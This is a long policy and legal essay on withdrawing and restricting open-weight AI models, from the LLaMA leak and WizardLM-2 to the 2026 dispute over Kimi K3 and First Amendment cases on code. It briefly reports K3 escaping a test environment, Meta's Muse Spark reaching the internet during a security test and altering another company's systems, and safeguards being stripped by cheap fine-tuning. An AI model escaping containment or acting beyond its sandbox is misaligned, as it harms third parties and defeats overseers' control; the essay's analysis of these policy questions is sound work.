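By the time the senators wrote, people had adapted LLaMA in ways that taking down the original files could not undo. One user ran the largest version on a single data-centre processor, and the software developer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca, which they took offline soon after because of its false answers and rising costs. Another team made Vicuna by training LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

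According to a July 2023 legal note on LexBlog, Vicuna, like LLaMA, was available only for noncommercial use. Businesses could expect a lawsuit if they built a product on either model, which gave them a reason to replace LLaMA. The company Together reproduced LLaMA's training dataset in a project called RedPajama, so that developers could train their own open models. Meta could not stop this with a copyright notice about its weights.

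Derived models are also harder to repair than the original. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. If the original developer publishes a corrected version, whoever made the derived model has to repeat the fine-tuning on that version to get the correction.

### Models that companies withdrew themselves

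Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test of whether the model produced toxic language. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve models before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot, so the board would have been able to block the release that morning. By evening, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

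People openly shared copies of WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it. One person wrote on a Hugging Face page that the files there were a re-upload of the ones Microsoft had taken down. The hosting company OctoAI, which had launched the model shortly before the withdrawal, kept it available under an "experimental" label and ran its own toxicity test. Novita AI, another host, still offered the model in October 2025, and a copy with Microsoft's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) description was online in July 2026. People had also compressed the largest version, with 141 billion weights, to 52 GB. This file is in the library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama's *wizardlm2:8x22b-q2_K* page showed 615,700 downloads of WizardLM-2 by March 2025.

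Microsoft had announced a third version, with 70 billion weights, but had not yet published it, so the company could still hold it back. Ollama's page lists only the other two.

Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, from Hugging Face in 2024, after the model had been public for almost two years. The page had already been at risk in an earlier dispute, when Hugging Face received a takedown request over rights that Stability AI might hold. According to the *Legal issue(s)* discussion page, Hugging Face flagged the model as disputed, waited for a formal legal request, and asked both companies to explain themselves in public. This gave Runway a chance to answer before the site removed anything, which the owners of the 403 GitHub repositories did not get.

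Runway's later deletion had little effect on the model's availability. The software organisation Comfy-Org uploaded an archive copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, whose hash matches that of Runway's file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so matching hashes mean the files are identical. In August 2026, Cloudflare's documentation page *stable-diffusion-v1-5-img2img* still listed a hosted version under Runway's name.

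Google removed only one way of using Gemma, its family of open-weight models. One of the models had generated false criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn, with links to fake news articles. She published a letter to Google on 31 October 2025. Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* that hours later the company announced it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API and download the weights. According to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), Google said it had never meant the model for consumers with factual questions.

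In a second letter, Blackburn (2025) objected that the removal did not affect the hundreds of applications already using Gemma. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded it, though the figure probably counts downloads, and one person can download a model many times. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could shut down only the models it hosted. Her best evidence was that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent allegations when she asked it the same question. This suggests that Google could have made Gemma safer before publishing it, though some of Gemini's protection may come from filters and search tools that run alongside the model.

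In July 2026 Microsoft deleted three versions of Mage-Flow, an image model with 4 billion weights, from Hugging Face. Users responded by sharing other download sites and advising one another to back up the code, according to 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*. In May of that year Meta had more success with a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, which had published altered versions of Llama models. Heretic removed them from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Meta knew whom to write to, and the project chose to comply, but this did not remove the copies that other people had already downloaded.

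### How much difference the extra effort makes

A withdrawal could still be useful if it deterred most people from getting the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects it to deter casual malicious users, and the download counts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 allow a partial test. The figures below are from Hugging Face, which counts downloads over the latest month. They all date from after Runway's deletion and cover the best-known replacement and two obscure copies.

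| Copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Date | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known replacement | April 2025 | 3.77 million |
| Best-known replacement | November 2025 | 2.36 million |
| Copy by the user ckpt | April 2025 | 9,410 |
| Copy by the user ZXC172 | July 2026 | 3 |

The first figure, from Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, shows that demand for the model was still huge more than half a year after the deletion. The replacement was easy to find because its address differed from Runway's only in the part before the slash. When the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum in July 2025 why Runway's page returned an error, someone replied with the new address. The later fall to the November figure on the *SD v1.5* page may simply reflect the arrival of better image models.

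The obscure copies support the argument for friction, since people evidently take the copy that is easiest to find. In April 2025 the replacement had about 400 times as many downloads as ckpt's copy, and hardly anyone used the one from ZXC172. If Hugging Face had also removed the popular replacement, some users would probably have given up, but others would have moved to the next copy, so downloads would have fallen by much less than a factor of 400.

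These figures do not show how much misuse a withdrawal prevents. They include automatic downloads by software, and there is no figure from before the deletion to compare them with. They also do not record what people wanted the model for, and someone planning a fraud has more reason to keep searching than someone who is just curious.

How hard it is to obtain a withdrawn model depends largely on hosts, which respond to legal risk. Meta had never licensed the public to share LLaMA, so GitHub and Hugging Face had good reason to cooperate with Meta. Microsoft had published WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable and allows anyone to use and share the files, even commercially. A host that kept the model after Microsoft deleted it could rely on that licence, but it could no longer expect corrections from Microsoft. A cautious company might also avoid a model that its maker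 had withdrawn because it lacked a safety test.

Weights can also spread quickly. Llama 3's 1.2 million downloads in its first week averaged more than 7,000 an hour. At that rate, a developer who noticed a mistake after three hours would find that the model had already been downloaded more than 20,000 times.

### Licence termination, deletion orders and watermarks

The original licence, Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, ended automatically if the holder broke its terms, and Meta could also end it at any time by giving notice. It did not require former holders to delete their copies, but later versions do. According to ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms, anyone whose Llama 3 licence Meta terminates must delete the weights and any models derived from them.

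A deletion clause is a serious threat to a business that has built Llama into its products, because Meta can find the business and sue it. The clause is of little use against an anonymous user, because Meta would need an address to send the notice to, and even then could not easily check whether the user had deleted the file. People who got LLaMA from the torrent had never accepted the licence, so Meta could not enforce the contract against them and had to rely on copyright.

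Government agencies and courts can order deletion without relying on a licence. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum was a known company within the agency's jurisdiction. A US injunction generally binds only the parties and people who knowingly act with them, so an order to delete a leaked model would need a separate defendant for almost every copy.

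People who share a file by torrent can see one another's internet addresses. Film companies have sued people after using these addresses to get their names from internet providers. A developer could do the same with a leaked model, but it would have to pursue people one at a time, many of them abroad, and it would miss anyone who got the file from a friend or hid their address.

A developer can watermark each recipient's copy with tiny changes to the weights, so that a leaked file points to the person who first received it. LLaMA's leaker accidentally included a similar identifier, a link in the torrent, and Presser expected Meta to find the person by comparing it with its list of approved applicants. Meta could then have sued the leaker, but the link could not be used to distinguish between the people who downloaded the torrent, because they all received the same one. Further training may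 also blur a mark in the weights. A written notice is even easier to remove. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who distributes the model to include a text file naming the licence, but a dishonest distributor can delete the file.

Watermarks are more useful before a leak, when they may discourage it. For that to work, recipients would have to know about the mark and believe that the developer would act on it. In the earlier example of 1,000 approved recipients, increasing each one's reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the chance of no leak from 37% to 90%.

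## Restricting models already published: the 2026 dispute over Chinese open weights

Meta and Microsoft could take down their own files, but the US government cannot take down a model that a Chinese company publishes, because the company is outside its jurisdiction and users around the world soon have copies. It can still decide what its own agencies use and buy, and it has power over American websites, cloud companies and other businesses. In 2026, officials, legislators and companies argued over how much of that power to use, and much of the argument concerned Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

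### Kimi K3 and the American companies that use Chinese models

Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July as a hosted model. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights could therefore make commercial sense, since other companies would run K3 on their own machines.

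Moonshot published the K3 weights on 27 July under its own licence, which lets most users run and modify the model freely. But a business that sells access to models and has revenue of more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The big American cloud companies are far above that threshold, so they need Moonshot's agreement to sell K3, whatever the US government decides.

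Nobody knows how widely American companies use Chinese models. The usual evidence comes from OpenRouter, a US service that passes customers' requests to many models. Uren (2026), in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, reports that in August 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OODA Loop's *China’s AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* gives nearly 60% for Chinese models alone. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so its customers may use Chinese models more than other companies do. But the figures could also be too low, because they leave out everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own servers.

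Two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating this use in April. On 20 November their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They had questioned three companies:

- Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It had said earlier that it ran mostly American models and used the Chinese ones only through US-based providers.
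- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

All three told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when a company pays for hosted access, but Uren notes that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to host an open-weight model itself.

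The investigation may have changed one company's plans without any order. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also had a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had bought it in August.

### Why export law leaves out published weights

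The United States controls exports of sensitive technology through the Export Administration Regulations, which do not cover "published" technology and software. 15 C.F.R. § 734.7 defines these as unclassified material that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. As a result, a developer may need a licence to send a controlled file to one customer abroad, yet anyone may download the same file once the developer has posted it publicly.

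Export law is mostly irrelevant to K3 because an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it. The same is true of models from Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, even though it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The listing restricts what American companies may send to Zhipu but does not stop them from downloading its models.

The government had considered restricting open weights before Chinese models became popular. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, compared three policies: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's report, says that restrictions could keep dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, from people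 who would misuse them, but would impede research and could drive talent and investment abroad. The risks would also persist if other countries with capable developers did not impose similar restrictions. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the export control list for the first time. The new entry, Export Control Classification Number 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this exclusion because it put most open models beyond the controls. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model,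 so each stronger open release, from any country, would have narrowed the control on closed models.

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described 4E091 as a requirement that Commerce was not enforcing. He writes that it excluded open weights because they cannot be contained after publication. Two months after the announcement, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish weights, so US policy moved from tolerating open models to promoting them.

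### What a government can still restrict

The release of K3 created the situation that NTIA had described two years earlier in its warning about other countries. Because the files are already published abroad, the US government has to act through the people and companies it can reach.

| Restriction | Who would have to comply | What it would leave untouched | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
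| Federal use | Government agencies | All private use | Order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies; a wider bill in committee |
| Federal contract work | Contractors and their suppliers | Their work for other customers | Same order; House chairmen want it to cover all Chinese models |
| Downloads | American sites such as Hugging Face | Foreign sites, torrents, existing copies | No ban |
| Cloud hosting | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller hosts | Foreign clouds, companies' own servers | No ban |
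| Commercial use | American businesses | Use abroad or in secret | No general ban; House chairmen propose one for sensitive functions of critical infrastructure |
| Future versions | American chip and data-centre companies | Models already published | New rule on remote use of advanced chips |

### Official use and procurement

The government has placed its strictest restrictions on its own computers. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and remove those they had. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS did not publish the order until October. Contractors then had to check whether they had supplied or used such products in government work, and had three business days to report any they found, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek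 Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

Most of the department's evidence concerns DeepSeek's own app and servers. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists the reasons: DeepSeek collects personal data when users open accounts, prompts may end up in China, and researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app. None of this applies to DeepSeek's weights running on an American server, which need no account and do not have to send anything to China. But DHS also said the models themselves might contain malware or other security flaws. A contractor who wanted to keep a tool built on the weights would have to rebut that claim, and could argue that the other evidence concerns a different product.

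The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law behind the order, lets affected companies make such arguments. An inter-agency council recommends each order and notifies the affected parties, who have 30 days to respond. If an agency then issues the order, those parties have 60 days from notice of it to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, which covers an earlier case. The rights of a small company whose product merely contains a DeepSeek model are less clear, since the council may never have notified it.

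Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, they need a product for a critical function. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that they had 60 days from the date of the order to apply. That period would have ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, so a supplier who first heard of the ban in October would have been too late to ask an agency to apply on its behalf. The secretary must review the order every year.

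The order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, so the order does not stop agencies from using K3. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January, but Gottheimer could reintroduce it then, when his party will control both chambers.

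An earlier proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025, would have required officials to keep a list of banned models. A developer could get its model off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controlled it, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025). If a ban instead depends only on where a company developed its model, test results showing that the model is safe are irrelevant.

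Any such ban also needs a definition of a Chinese model. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Lawfare reported that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own Qwen-derived model in June. Officials would have to decide whether that model is Brazilian or Chinese, and whether an American model relies on a Chinese one if it was trained partly on the Chinese model's answers.

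Garbarino and Moolenaar see this as the main difference from earlier Chinese technology. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks, but engineers could at least find the equipment. They write in the House Homeland Security Committee's report that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and built into other products without any sign of its origin. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that one of their 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. This would help with suppliers who know which models their products contain and report them honestly.

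### Could a ban reach platforms and cloud companies?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the government should go beyond procurement by testing open-weight models for danger and outlawing those that fail. Tony Peng, who reports on AI, objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the files. MacCarthy replies that people who want to use a dangerous model have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service such as Amazon's, and that US law can reach both.

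Peng is right about how the weights spread, although "minutes" is too short for K3. Its weights take up about 1.4 TB, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Copying them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take just over three hours, which is still faster than any government could draft and enforce a ban.

MacCarthy's argument is stronger about running the model. K3's weights take up 1,400 GB, so holding them in memory requires at least eighteen 80 GB processors. At the price Solaiman and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 405B, these would cost nearly $500,000, so most people who want to use K3 need a host. If every American host dropped the model, casual users in the United States would lose it, including those with bad intentions. A ban would do much less to restrict small models that run on a laptop.

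A well-organised criminal group could still rent processors in another country or buy its own. The House Homeland Security Committee's report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An attacker can run such a tool from a server outside American jurisdiction. The chairmen also cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A British government test, however, found K3's hacking abilities far behind those of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

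MacCarthy compares his proposal with gun control and with laws against child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. Weights are more like the images than the guns, because people can copy them without limit. Laws against such images have driven them off ordinary websites without eliminating them, and a ban on weights could probably achieve about as much. How useful that would be depends on the danger. Keeping a model away from most would-be fraudsters would prevent many crimes, but if the danger is a biological weapon, one group with a copy may be enough to cause the harm.

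He accepts that servers and companies abroad are the real gap, and proposes to close it by cooperating with China. He would also make access to the American market conditional on safety tests. That might influence Moonshot, because it can charge large American hosts under K3's licence. It would give Washington less leverage over a developer that publishes under the MIT licence, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.2, because hosts owe that developer no licence fees.

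The administration has also threatened sanctions. OODA Loop reported that a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign models that turned out to be built on stolen American intellectual property. Sanctions would make it illegal for an American cloud company to sign the agreement that K3's licence requires, but they would not disable any existing copies.

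An outright ban could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech because the models are freely available online, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whose comments to CNBC are reported in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He preferred procurement rules combined with published findings about security risks. The government has much more freedom to choose what it buys than to forbid people from publishing or reading a file. A platform or researcher could therefore challenge a hosting ban on constitutional grounds, but the same argument would be of little use to a company that had only lost a government contract.

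### The competition argument

Companies that favour open models defended them in an open letter on 24 July. Early signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, and OpenAI and Google joined when the list doubled to 50 within a day. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, argues that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on open weights without training a model themselves or paying frontier-model prices. Nearly 200 start-ups also opposed broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. They feared higher costs and more power for the largest closed-model companies. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he also opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's abilities and the risk of misuse.

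The signatories had commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells processors for running models, so it gains when thousands of companies host their own. But the price gap is real, and the House chairmen themselves concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes with the Chinese models on price and performance. They recommended a national programme to build one, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

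The strength of the competition argument depends on the measure. A ban on federal use would barely affect a start-up with no government customers, but a ban on hosting would hit it hard. A small company can seldom afford half a million dollars' worth of processors to run the model itself, while a large one could buy them or switch to an expensive American model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes a middle course that keeps models open and has the companies that provide access to them deal with misuse. Like MacCarthy's ban, this would work through the hosts, but they would block abusive customers instead of dropping the model for everyone.

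Restrictions on American models can also send customers to Chinese ones. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government restricted two of Anthropic's hosted models in June, and advertised it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run. Z.AI must have prepared the release earlier, but the order gave it a good argument, because a customer who holds the weights does not have to worry that a government will switch the model off.

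### The gap in the federal safety review

The Trump administration's voluntary safety review, based on an executive order of 2 June, gives the government early access to new frontier models but apparently does not cover open-weight ones. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which began after some officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models. He agrees with the campaigners that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he objects to exempting them from safety testing because they can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. For instance, security researchers reported that K3 had escaped from a test environment.

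A government review could test open-weight models with their refusals trained away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would address the common objection that testing a model's safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. That answer is less convincing, because a provider can refuse to fine-tune a hosted model and can cut off a customer who is distilling it.

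For Chinese models, the exemption may not matter much. Moonshot was unlikely to submit K3 to an American agency before release, and afterwards the agency could download it like anyone else. The US and UK governments assessed K3 together, and Just Security cites this as proof that they can test a new model and publish the results within days. A former State Department official writes there that the US government had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

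The exemption matters more for American developers, whom the government can ask to wait. In July, Meta opened its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 to the public. In August it disclosed that during a security test the model had reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to test the new version less rigorously than the old one. If anything, it is a reason to test it more thoroughly, since Meta can later correct a hosted model but not copies of published weights. Meta does not appear to have published the Muse Spark 1.2 weights yet, and has not made clear what licence it would use. The open-weight model it unveiled in August was a different model, Muse Glimmer, according to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China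 tech race*.

### Future versions

A government has more influence over models that do not exist yet. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. One candidate is the supply of advanced chips. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely through data centres abroad. The rule could delay K3's successors, but it does not affect K3 itself, which Moonshot has already trained and published.

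The Chinese government could also cut off the supply of new models. President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI at the World AI Conference in July, but his government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American companies that had built products on K3 would get no newer versions, and the House chairmen warn that replacing a model can take months of work.

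## Licensing publication: encryption code and printable gun files in US courts

American developers do not currently need a licence to publish model weights, because export law excludes published files. If the government required one, developers could argue that the rule violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. US courts have heard this argument in disputes over encryption software and files for printing guns. In both, officials wanted people to get permission before posting files that anyone in the world could copy.

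### Freedman v. Maryland and prior restraint

A prior restraint blocks publication in advance, whereas an ordinary criminal law punishes it afterwards. American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, but a licensing system can survive if it has strong enough procedural safeguards. The standard list of safeguards comes from a film censorship case. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them, and convicted Ronald Freedman for showing *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without doing so. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film.

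The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It allowed Freedman to attack the whole system even though he could have had a licence for the asking. States could still demand to see films in advance, but only under these conditions:

- The censor has a short, fixed period in which to either grant a licence or go to court to stop the film.
- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
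- A court reaches a final decision promptly, and any ban before then lasts for the shortest possible time.

Maryland's system met none of these requirements. The board had no deadline, the exhibitor had to start the court case, and the ban stayed in force until the case was over. In the only appeal with a recorded length, the first ruling took four months and final clearance of the film took six. The justices expected that few exhibitors would sue, since one film is seldom worth a lawsuit and a distributor could show it in most other states without one. Most of the censor's decisions would therefore be final. The justices also suspected that a board whose job is to censor would undervalue free expression. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case.

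Two justices would have banned film censorship altogether, however quick the procedure. The majority's conditions had nearly the same effect. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, Maryland rewrote its law and continued censoring films until 1981, but every other state that censored films stopped within two years of the ruling.

The Supreme Court did not set a number of days, because the right limit depends on the industry. Distributors schedule films long in advance, so they could submit them early and have a ruling before the premiere. An AI developer could likewise submit a model while still testing it. But the Court warned that an exhibitor who won too late might have missed the best time to show the film, and that danger is greater for AI models. Based on the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability, a six-month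 case could last through most or all of a new model's lead over them.

### Bernstein's encryption program

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in two programs written in C, and in English instructions that translated the programs almost line by line. He asked the State Department whether he could publish these. It replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of them, and he sued in 1995.

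During the case, the government transferred control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, but Bernstein still needed a licence. Under Commerce's rules, posting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it if foreigners could get access, though printing the same code in a book did not. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

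The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for Bernstein, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In May 1999 a three-judge panel upheld her decision two to one. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the majority first had to establish that the code was speech, since the *Freedman* safeguards apply only to speech. People can read source code, such as Bernstein's C programs, but a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, the machine's own instructions. Cryptographers had told the court that they use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. The majority compared this to the way mathematicians use equations.

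The government replied that it was regulating only what the code did, which was to control a computer. The majority thought this argument would permit too much regulation, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands and the government could then restrict speech on the ground that it had a function.

The licensing system failed the *Freedman* test. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application, but it could refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish within a "reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. The majority also found that "national security and foreign policy interests" was such a vague standard that it hardly limited officials. Some cryptographers had already begun to censor themselves for fear of harming later applications.

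Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because most people who export encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. In his view, Bernstein could argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but he could not have them struck down for everyone. If courts applied this distinction to AI, a university researcher might win the right to publish one model while a licence requirement remained in force for companies.

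Bernstein lost his appeals victory in September 1999, when the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. Commerce had been able to keep enforcing its rules during the appeal because Patel had suspended her order against the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 she held that he lacked standing, the personal stake in a dispute that a plaintiff needs to sue. Eight years of litigation had produced no binding appeals ruling, but the digital rights organisation EFF, which represented Bernstein, credits the case with changing the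 export rules.

### Are model weights speech?

Although the *Bernstein* opinion has no legal force, other courts have borrowed from it. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit extended protection to a program for unlocking DVDs, including its object code. The court still upheld a ban on posting the program because the ban targeted what the program did. A court could therefore accept that model weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on releasing them.

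EFF wrote in June 2026 that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same free speech concerns as restrictions on encryption code. CDT (2024), another digital rights group, had told the Commerce Department's NTIA that the First Amendment might limit what the government could do about open models.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He points out that the *Bernstein* opinion depended on people being able to read source code. Even a skilled engineer cannot tell what weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software, so weights resemble object code, on which the *Bernstein* majority expressed no opinion. Rozenshtein also cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* because its reasoning would make almost any object count as speech about itself.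 For example, taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that does not make handing one over speech.

Rozenshtein argues that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. This is his answer to the objection that weights are scientific data, which are often just as unreadable but may still deserve protection when published, as with the raw output of a seismograph. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, scholars who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, agreed that the free speech objection to it was weak.

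Developers have one good argument from *Bernstein*, which is that published weights let outsiders check a developer's results, as with gpt-oss. The majority valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and check whether the method was secure. But source code states the method, whereas weights are the product of one, so Kerr's padlock is a better comparison for weights than for Snuffle. Rozenshtein is probably right about most releases, though a researcher who publishes a small model alongside a paper so that others can verify its findings would have a stronger case than a company that publishes one for customers to use.

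In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case on printable guns, that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. Anyone who claims protection has to show an expressive use. A developer challenging a licence requirement for weights in that court would therefore need evidence of how people study the weights, much like the statements from cryptographers that Bernstein submitted.

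Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Users may have a right to run a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. He doubts this right would help many people who want weights, because most users rely on hosted models, which they would still have. By the same reasoning, an order shutting down a hosted model should raise a more serious free speech problem for users than a ban on downloading weights. A licensing requirement that covered research papers or training code would also be easier to challenge than one limited to weights, because people write papers and code for others to read.

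### The printable gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes access to guns, began posting files for 3D printers in 2012. One set was for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. On 8 May 2013 the State Department told the organisation to take the files down while the department reviewed whether posting them had been an illegal arms export. People had already downloaded them hundreds of thousands of times, according to Judge Jones's dissent in the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

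Defense Distributed removed the files and asked the State Department to decide which of them fell under the export rules. The department was supposed to answer within 45 days but took nearly two years. According to Lawfare, it found that six of the original files needed a licence. By then anyone could get the files from The Pirate Bay, a foreign torrent site. The department had closed the original source, much as Meta later did by shutting off its LLaMA download link, but it had no power over the copies.

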